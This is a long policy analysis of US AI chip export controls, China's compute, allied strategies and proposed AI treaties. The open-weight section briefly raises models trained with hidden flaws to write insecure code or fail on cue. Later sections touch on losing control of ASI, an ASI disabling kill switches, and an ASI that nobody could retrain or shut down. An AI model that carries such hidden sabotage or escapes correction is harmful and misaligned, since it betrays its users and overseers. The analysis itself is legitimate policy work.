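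BIS then approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped.

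The Chinese government was partly responsible for the delay. Chinese companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, because they had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its 25 percent.

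On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). His testimony is good evidence that the sales had not yet strengthened China much, but it is not good evidence that BIS was holding them back. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

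In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the H200s that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China. By November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China.

### The position in December 2026

Chinese companies could also get American compute by renting it. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, but a Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner, and Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced chips. BIS restricted this practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS now claims the practice was illegal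 all along.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. This limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between sites that operate together. But copies of a finished model can run at sites that operate independently, so the limit may do more to prevent Chinese companies from training models abroad than from running them there.

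The November rule also affects American partners. Exporters need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, a treaty ally. There are exceptions for some American companies and, in the Emirates, for approved entities. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says new limits on chip factories will immediately disrupt many Israeli chip designers. The November rule formally repealed the diffusion rule and its worldwide caps, but Washington still decides country by country who may buy chips.

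Congress may make the controls harder to reverse. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories. The Match Act would put more pressure on foreign companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three was law in early December.

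### How much compute China has

Estimates of national shares differ because they count different things. The first row below comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is the source of the shares Segal cites. The second comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the third from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
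|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75 percent | 15 percent |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | Over 70 percent (five companies) | Just over 5 percent |

The estimate by location gives the United States about seven times as much compute as China, not far from the tenfold gap in the earlier example. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese supercomputers are lower bounds, because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

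Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. If the highest estimate were correct and the rest of the total stayed the same, China would have about 2.9 million, compared with about 5 million for Google alone.

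Trade records suggest that smuggling is common. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a California server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to *5G CATS* (2026). Investigators usually reconstruct such deals from shipping and payment records months or years later, and by then the chips may already have been used to train a model.

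China's own chips have not made up for the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. But Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports stopped for a time. According to Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

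### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, which seems surprisingly little given that China has a seventh of America's compute. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, China has about as much compute as America had 20 months earlier. If national compute alone determined the quality of a country's best model, China would be nearly three times as far behind as it is.

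One reason is that no developer trains a model with all of its country's compute. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, and several train competing models, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one training run can partly close the gap. Imitators can also learn from published research and distillation. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised Chinese companies' costs but also led them to develop models that need less compute.

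The shortage may therefore limit how widely China can use its models more than how good its best model is. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips for serving customers could explain this gap, but so could the much lower prices that Chinese companies charge. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, so the shortage has not prevented mass use of simple AI services. Running millions of agents that work for hours at a time would require far more compute per user.

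### Whether the controls preserve the lead

People who favour the controls can point to the sales that BIS approved. An H200 has about the same maximum computing power as an H100, so 880,000 of them would have added more than 40 percent to the 2 million that Epoch's estimates imply. The figure is approximate because some of the approved chips were AMD's and part of the allowance had to stay abroad. The controls can be useful despite some smuggling, as long as they leave China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought.

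Critics reply that the controls force Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei instead of Nvidia, and that Huawei can use the money and experience to make better chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated it to Congress on 1 December, but he also conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

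When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026, the Chinese government discouraged purchases. This weakens the critics' argument, because the Chinese government apparently wants its own chip industry whatever American policy is. More Nvidia sales might still have slowed that industry, since Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

The argument is also much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but a shortage of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many Huawei can supply. A government that wanted to slow Chinese substitution could in principle sell China some finished chips and still refuse to sell it the machines that make them, though the chips would let China build more AI in the meantime.

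Whether the greater risk for the United States is supplying chips to China or pushing China to make its own depends on when ASI arrives. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, Chinese factories will have little time to catch up, and denying China chips now will matter. If it is 15 years away, a temporary shortage may not be worth creating a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers.

The controls may also reduce American influence in other countries, because a government that cannot get enough American chips has a good reason to choose a free Chinese model that needs fewer of them. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese open-weight models are becoming the default choice for governments in poorer countries that want their own AI, and reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. The essay also claims that the gap between American and Chinese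 models has shrunk to two or three months, but it gives no source, and most other estimates are longer.

Tracking exported chips could prevent smuggling without limiting honest buyers, but it could also make buyers trust American chips less. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors for American government audits. An allied defence ministry may not want Washington to know where its military computers are.

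### What American AI needs from other countries

The United States designs the leading AI chips but depends on other countries to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon, the light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits, and many of the machines that process them.

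Each of these countries could in principle disrupt American AI by stopping the supply of new chips. Existing data centres would keep working, so the effect would build gradually, but it would be large within a year. If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, a year without new chips would leave the United States with about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Japan used such leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies kept most of their production going, and their government paid to develop other sources. The controls frightened South Korea but also gave it a strong reason to become less dependent on Japan, much as American controls have done with China.

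An allied government would struggle to use this power against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, Nvidia and other American companies are among TSMC's most important customers, and all four suppliers rely on American military help to deter their neighbours. Washington also claims authority over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology. It used that authority in December 2024 to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The allies' leverage is more useful for bargaining over the details of controls or access to American models than for threatening to stop supplies.

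The Match Act, for example, would have American officials negotiate with key allies first and then impose the restrictions on foreign companies anyway. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a policy whose main benefit is a longer American lead. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from repairing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers have since softened it to allow repairs with American permission.

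American controls on China work only if the allies cooperate. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* relays a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei obtained large amounts of banned Samsung memory through intermediaries. WireScreen sells supply-chain data, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. Still, American officials cannot easily stop this kind of diversion between two Asian companies without help from the governments there.

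### The dependence on Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war or blockade could stop the supply of new AI chips to the United States, and for years the factories that TSMC is building in Arizona would replace only part of that supply. Any plan for an American lead in ASI that needs several more years of chip production therefore depends on peace around Taiwan during that time.

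A blockade would hurt China too. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. That should deter a Chinese government that cares mainly about growth, but it might not deter one that expected an American ASI to end China's independence.

Even then, cutting off Taiwan would do more to freeze the American lead than to reverse it. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and at its present rate Huawei would need decades to produce as many. China would gain time, but American companies could still train better models on their existing chips by improving their algorithms. If they were already close to ASI, a blockade might come too late to stop them.

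TSMC's factories in Taiwan give the United States an added reason to defend the island. That reason lasts only while the factories are hard to replace, so Taiwan's government has an incentive to keep the most advanced production at home. The United States has an interest in moving that production to its own soil, because each new factory in Arizona makes American AI less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan. But each one also weakens a future president's reason to risk a war for the island.

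## The allies' choice: rely on the United States, pool resources or build alone

Taiwan's government has reason to fear that the United States will need the island less once America can make its own chips. Other allies could face a similar problem on a larger scale. A United States with superintelligence could protect Japan or Germany much better than it can today, but it might need their bases, factories and soldiers much less.

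### Protection and bargaining power

An ally gains from an American lead if American forces become better at stopping an attack on it. Better sensors could find Chinese ships near Japan, and cheaper interceptors could stop more of the missiles that Russia might fire at Germany. Japan and Germany would then be safer without matching American spending, as long as the United States was willing to fight for them.

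Bargaining power depends on how much each side would lose if the alliance ended. The United States would lose much today, because its forces use bases in allied countries and its AI companies need chipmaking inputs from allies. Superintelligence might help the United States replace both while making allies more dependent on American models. An ally could therefore be safer from China or Russia but less able to refuse American demands.

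Britain and France would keep some independent power as long as their nuclear submarines could survive an attack. Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, so they have more to lose if an American president withdraws protection. But they make many of the machines, materials and components that an AI-driven economy would need, which gives Washington a reason to keep them as allies.

Scholars of alliances distinguish the fear of abandonment from the fear of entrapment, which means being drawn into a partner's war. American allies have grounds for both. The United States has used its security guarantees to extract trade concessions and has pressured Denmark, a NATO member, over Greenland. In June 2026 it cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models, though American users lost access too. Hosting American data centres could make abandonment less likely, but the data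 centres might become targets in a war over AI.

Many governments hope that "sovereign AI" will reduce their dependence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. In this debate, a middle power is a country that has considerable wealth or influence but cannot match the United States or China. It could pursue its interests inside an American coalition, through a joint project with similar countries, or alone.

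### A coalition led by the United States

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei hopes that as more countries join, even adversaries will find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

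In June 2026 Amodei gave more details in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, exchange intelligence and defend one another against adversaries' AI. Together they would make sure they had enough drones, cyberdefences and computing power for classified work. They would have to reject AI-powered repression at home, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

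Amodei's own view of AI's military importance makes that last promise hard to keep. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, an ally whose forces got American models three years late would be nearly as helpless against the United States as an adversary. Sharing chips does not solve this problem if American companies keep the best models, and Amodei does not explain what members could do if Washington withheld those models.

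O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, pays more attention to enforcement. His framework has three commitments:

- Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes.
- The states that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through subsidised access to models, reserved computing power or cash.
- Members would stop outsiders from acquiring dangerous AI, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

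Shared benefits are meant to compensate members for following the rules, and export controls are meant to keep outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring them. An intergovernmental body would set standards, member states would write them into law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to the best chips and models.

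The threat of expulsion would work well against a small member but not against the United States, because the other members would lose most of the best models if it left. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but the allies would need a way to enforce them. He also admits that the framework works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. An ASI project run by the Pentagon would not meet the first condition and would probably make good-faith regulation harder.

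Generous sharing could weaken the coalition too. If a country received powerful chips or a copy of a model and then left the coalition, it could keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but do little damage if it defects. Access to chips or models over the internet fits that description because the supplier can switch it off, but allies fear being cut off.

The United States already leads a looser coalition called Pax Silica, which aims to make AI supply chains more secure. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among its 24 signatories. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, and the wording could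 also cover an independent project by allies. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

Some American strategists openly want allies to depend on American computing power. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to promote useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries would seek less frontier computing power of their own. It also wanted safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power.

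The Emirates show what a country can get by aligning with Washington on good terms. They were the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House says they gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for large investments and privileged access to American AI, and calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state". They had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with, but the November chip rule still did not fully exempt them.

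China would probably see a coalition seeking military superiority as a threat. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and lead to an arms race. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. One critic quoted by Mateusz calls the result a "suicide race", because both sides would cut corners on safety and they would both lose if either built an ASI it could not control.

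Supporters can reply that China may build ASI whatever the democracies do, and that the democracies would be easier to overtake if they were divided. Anthropic argues that America and its allies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were kept short of chips, so allies should check its argument carefully, but the figures do support its claim of a lead.

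### A joint allied project

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks middle powers should build frontier models together. He told Reed that a group of allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than half a percent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea, so they could afford it if they agreed to pay.

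Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Leicht's project would spend about 18 percent as much each year, and that share would fall if American spending kept growing. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the five companies also use their data centres to serve customers, while the allies could concentrate on training. But the allies would be starting years late, and they would need to hire researchers who already work for American companies.

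European plans are much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. The EU and its member states offered up to €10 billion and hoped to attract at least €20 billion of private money. The total, €30 billion (about $35 billion), is 5 percent of what the five American companies expect to spend in one year. The first gigafactories should open around the middle of 2028. That would be too late to affect who builds ASI if it arrives in 2027, as some forecasters think it might.

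Brookings recommends that middle powers adopt "modular sovereignty" instead of trying to match the United States. They would pool the most expensive work, such as large training runs and data centres, while each country builds its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and ports, where American companies are less dominant. China is a formidable competitor in this area and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings wants the allies to focus on critical systems for which governments would reject a Chinese supplier at any price.

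Government purchasing could pay for much of this. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 1 percent of that to the joint project's products would give it €20 billion in sales a year, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. The suppliers could then borrow against those orders. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign companies but include exceptions for security.

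Two earlier European projects show why the organisation of a joint project matters. Airbus had its own finances, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, and it became a serious competitor to Boeing. Gaia-X, a plan to link European cloud services, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings proposes tying access to each member's contribution and requiring a supermajority for major spending, so that no country could dominate the project or block it alone. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also favours partnerships between countries with complementary strengths over independence that none of them can achieve.

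Allies would find it harder to share control of a military model than of an industrial one. If France wanted to use a jointly owned model to plan an attack and Japan objected, the members might need weeks to reach a supermajority. They could avoid this delay by giving each country its own copy. But then one member's carelessness could let a spy steal the model they all use, and any member could use it in a war that the others opposed.

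Washington might also resist the project. Brookings suggests that the United States could attach conditions to chip exports, restrict access to American cloud services, impose trade measures, or use its military relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Some members might leave rather than risk losing American protection. That risk would frighten Japan and South Korea more than most EU countries, because China and North Korea are nearby. China might try to divide the group by offering cheap models to some members.

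### National programmes and open-weight models

Japan's most ambitious national project, Noetra, has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations, and its participants include Sony, SoftBank and Honda. It is developing models that can work with robots and machines. It could train them on data that Japanese factories have collected over decades, which American and Chinese developers cannot easily copy. Noetra plans to produce a general model around the 2028 fiscal year and one designed for the physical world around 2030.

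Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each were as powerful as ten H100s, the cluster would have only about 5.5 percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Google alone has. Noetra would also need American export licences to replace the chips. It could be very useful to Japanese manufacturers, but a project of this size is unlikely to reach ASI first.

South Korea's government is backing a competition between groups of companies to build Korean AI models. The country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. That is a good result for a country of its size, but the Korean models are still weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. Europe's best-known AI company, France's Mistral, has not made Europe independent, because it relies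 on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

A country can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it. Nobody can withdraw a copy it already has, and its armed forces can run the model on an isolated network. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so they are very good insurance for ordinary uses. If Washington cut off a German hospital's access to an American model, the hospital could switch to a slightly worse one, provided engineers had prepared for the change.

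However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese developer could have trained a model to write insecure code or fail in certain circumstances, and an allied army's tests might not reveal this. The army would also need chips to run the model. Above all, a country that built an ASI would have little reason to publish it, so new open-weight models could stop appearing just when being four months behind became much more dangerous.

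Chinese developers would probably welcome an ally's use of their models because it would weaken American influence. The United States might accept open models in shops and offices but object to Chinese ones in systems that handle NATO secrets. Allies could avoid the dispute by developing an open-weight model together, although that would bring back some of the drawbacks of a joint project.

National programmes make more sense if AI advances gradually. Segal writes that middle powers hope using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. They may be right. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI creates wealth only in combination with factories, skilled people, trusted brands and other things, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed for customers, much of the profit could go to the owners of those factories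 and brands.

This depends on access to good models and on allied factories remaining hard to replace. If ASI and robots could quickly build better factories in Texas, Germany's existing ones would lose much of their value. Forethought itself describes a scenario in which superintelligence eventually allows the United States to produce 99 percent of the world's economic output.

The table compares the three strategies. The costs are for the allies, and the likely reactions are judgements, not announced policies.

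| | US-led coalition | Joint allied project | National capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the models and data centres | American companies and Washington control the models; allies may host data centres | Members share control but need American chips | Each country controls its own copies and data centres but needs American chips |
| Cost compared with over $700 billion of American spending in 2026 | Low, because American companies pay for training | About $125 billion a year for frontier models | Usually billions; much less with open-weight models |
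| If ASI arrives | Strong protection if Washington shares it, little recourse if not | Some independence if the project is close behind, very little otherwise | Very little independence |
| If ASI does not arrive | Good models and shared defences, but a risk of being cut off | Useful industries and more bargaining power | Useful applications and a fallback if access ends |
| Likely American reaction | Support, with conditions | Pressure on chips, trade or security ties | Tolerance, except for Chinese models in sensitive systems |
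| Likely Chinese reaction | Faster military and AI development | Offers to individual members | Cheap models in exchange for influence |

A country could combine parts of all three approaches. South Korea, for example, could use American models for most defence work, join Japan in training industrial models, and keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies. This would cost less than building a rival to OpenAI and would limit the damage if Washington cut off access in a trade dispute. It would not protect South Korea if the United States had ASI and was determined to dominate the country.

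### Whether allies could restrain an American ASI project

Allies might object to an American ASI project because they fear a war with China, a loss of control or American domination. Their most obvious way to stop it would be to withhold chips and the machines that make them. This might delay a project that needed several more years, but it might not stop one that was months from success, because existing data centres would keep working.

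Allies would therefore have to act early, when they would be least sure that the project was dangerous. They would also have to act together, because the plan would fail if the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines but Taiwan kept exporting chips made with the machines it already had. Washington could threaten to withdraw its troops, and could develop its own suppliers over several years. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that middle powers acting alone are largely unable to make a superpower halt. But its model assumes that access to AI determines almost everything else, and the paper acknowledges that outcomes are much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research.

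Forethought suggests a more drastic measure, in which allies would refuse to supply chips unless they received "kill switches" able to destroy American data centres. They could use the switches if the United States obtained ASI and then cut them off. An American president seems very unlikely to accept this. A hacker might trigger the switches, China might steal the codes, and an ASI capable of threatening the allies might also be able to disable the switches. The United States could also keep a copy of the model elsewhere.

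Forethought also proposes that allies ask the United States to design its ASI to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. America could still become extremely rich and defend itself. But the promise would be fully binding only if no later president could retrain the ASI, switch it off or build another without the restriction. Forethought recognises that this would mean permanently giving an AI system power over the American government, which many Americans would consider insane. Allies would also struggle to verify the promise, because they would need to know both how the ASI was trained and that nobody could overpower it later.

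Allies would have a better chance with more modest requests, such as asking to see the rules that American military models follow and insisting that the models obey international law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even this would be difficult, since the Pentagon treated the company's ability to train restrictions into Claude as a security risk. But allies might get some of what they want if they ask before the United States has ASI, while it still needs their chipmaking machines and memory chips.

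### Whether allies should help the project succeed

Forethought thinks middle powers should help the United States beat China and demand access to frontier AI in return. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host American data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and become important customers, so that the United States would lose more by cutting off their access. If Washington still refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

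The threat to side with China is much more believable from some allies than from others. The Netherlands is far from China and already loses money because of American export controls. Japan and Taiwan would be arming the country they most fear, and Taiwan might not survive the decision. Forethought admits that siding with China is far outside current political debate. An ally that made the threat too openly might also persuade Washington to replace it as a supplier sooner.

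*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the strategy of backing one superpower and hoping it wins the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the superpower gets ASI first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. The superpower must then also choose to respect its ally's independence, because the ally would have no way to resist.

Suppose the United States has a 70 percent chance of building ASI before China. If it does, it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, then a 90 percent chance of avoiding a major war, then an 80 percent chance of respecting its allies. The chance that all four happen is about 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an ally should care about more than who wins. If allied help raised the chance of winning to 80 percent but rushed the race enough to lower the chance of keeping control to 70 percent, the chance of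 all four would still be about 40 percent.

Helping the United States is more attractive to an ally that thinks China will soon build ASI unless America does so first, and less attractive to one that thinks China would agree to stop or that the United States would use ASI to dominate its friends as well as its enemies. Mateusz points out that people who favour a race often take for granted that American supremacy would be beneficial. That may be easier to assume in Washington than in Copenhagen, where the government has already faced American pressure over Greenland.

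An ally can also help with some parts of the project and not others. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, which makes them safer without necessarily speeding up their development. Germany could supply equipment for cyberdefence but refuse to host a data centre for training ASI. Such help would give both countries something to offer Washington, but neither could be sure that a president with ASI would still want it.

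## Proposed treaties and the US-China talks

A US ally might prefer rules that stop any country from building ASI alone if it cannot be sure how a US president with ASI would treat it. But a treaty can also preserve inequality, because the country with the best models would stay ahead if every country stopped work on the same day.

### The nuclear non-proliferation treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is an unequal agreement that nearly every country has joined. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear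 powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons.

West Germany and Japan could probably have built nuclear weapons. They joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the United States promised to protect them and partly because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and experts believe that all three now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the treaty allows on three months' notice.

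An AI treaty could have a cut-off date like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If, for example, only countries whose developers had trained a frontier model by the end of 2026 could go on training them, the United States would qualify, and China probably would too. Germany and Japan would be in roughly the position they accepted when they ratified the nuclear treaty in the 1970s, and India would have the same objection it had to that treaty.

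This privilege would be harder to preserve than the nuclear one because a model from 2026 may be obsolete in a year or two, while a bomb from 1970 can still destroy a city. The privileged states would therefore have to keep developing AI, which many supporters of a treaty want to prevent.

A state that is behind also has little reason to accept a freeze. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no talks on reducing their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because it has far fewer warheads than the other two. It could likewise refuse a halt to AI development if it is behind in AI.

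### Four possible agreements

Proposals for limiting advanced AI differ in how much they would change:

- A halt would stop the training of more powerful models, while a cap would allow training runs up to a set number of computer operations.
- A single international project would build the most advanced AI for all its members, who would ban such work elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 plan by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium.
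- Shared safety standards would let companies keep developing AI if outside auditors found that they met common rules.
- An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose it in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

The table gives the likely effects of each. They are judgements, since nobody has negotiated any of these agreements in detail.

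| | Who keeps a lead | Who is locked out | What non-members receive | Why a member might leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The United States | Everyone still trying to catch up | Existing open-weight models | It suspects cheating or thinks ASI is close |
| Cap | The country with the most chips | Anyone who wants a larger model | Open-weight models below the cap | The same reasons, or a cap that blocks valuable civilian work |
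| International project | The members, and especially the host | Private companies and non-members | Whatever the members agree to share | It thinks it could build ASI alone |
| Shared standards | Today's leading companies | Developers that cannot pass or afford the audits | Safer products but no say in the rules | Rivals outside gain by ignoring the rules |
| AI cartel | The founding states and companies | Suppliers without the cartel's approval | Civilian AI on the members' terms | It could gain more by hiding its military AI |

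China would much prefer a cap to a halt. If both countries stopped training today, the United States would keep the better models. China is about seven months behind, so if they instead agreed on a cap that the best American models had just reached, Chinese developers could have models of much the same quality seven months later, unless American companies had kept better algorithms secret. The main American advantage would then be the ability to run many more copies, because the United States would still have about seven times as much compute.

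Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban ASI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such a law would stop American companies but not Chinese ones.

A joint project would most help countries that could not build ASI themselves. Japan, for example, would get a vote and a share of the benefits. The United States would give up the most. President Trump raised this objection in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

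The order of the steps would also cause trouble. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. In an AI project, one member would have to hand over its models and data centres first. If most of the computers were in Texas, an American president could later seize them, and the other members could oppose this only with their votes. Spreading the computers across several countries would reduce this danger but make training slower and theft easier.

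Shared standards would change the balance of power least, which makes them the easiest of the four to agree on, but they would do little for a country that fears American dominance. The EU's AI Act already has special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe. However, the act exempts military systems. Auditing would also require more openness than companies have shown. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and it would surely be more cautious with inspectors from China.

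### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons programmes need equipment that inspectors can observe and that has few other uses. Civilian and military AI often use the same software and chips, so to be sure a country was obeying a limit, inspectors would have to look into its military and economic secrets.

The proposal would make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as a whole. Members of the cartel might require military systems to have verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments could pay more for approved products and help with compliance costs, while those that refused could lose access to lucrative markets. The collection's editors admire the idea but note that it replaces a technical problem with a political one.

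Separating military from civilian models would be hard. The Pentagon and ordinary customers, for example, used versions of the same general-purpose model, Claude. A cartel could require separate chips for military models, but armed forces would then lose some of the savings from buying commercial technology. They might also object to any marking that helped an enemy recognise their systems in a war.

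The bigger weakness is that labeling a system civilian does not limit what it can do. A company with a civilian ASI could probably adapt it for military use very quickly. The cartel might prevent misunderstandings between armed forces, but it would be unlikely to stop the first owner of ASI from gaining a decisive advantage.

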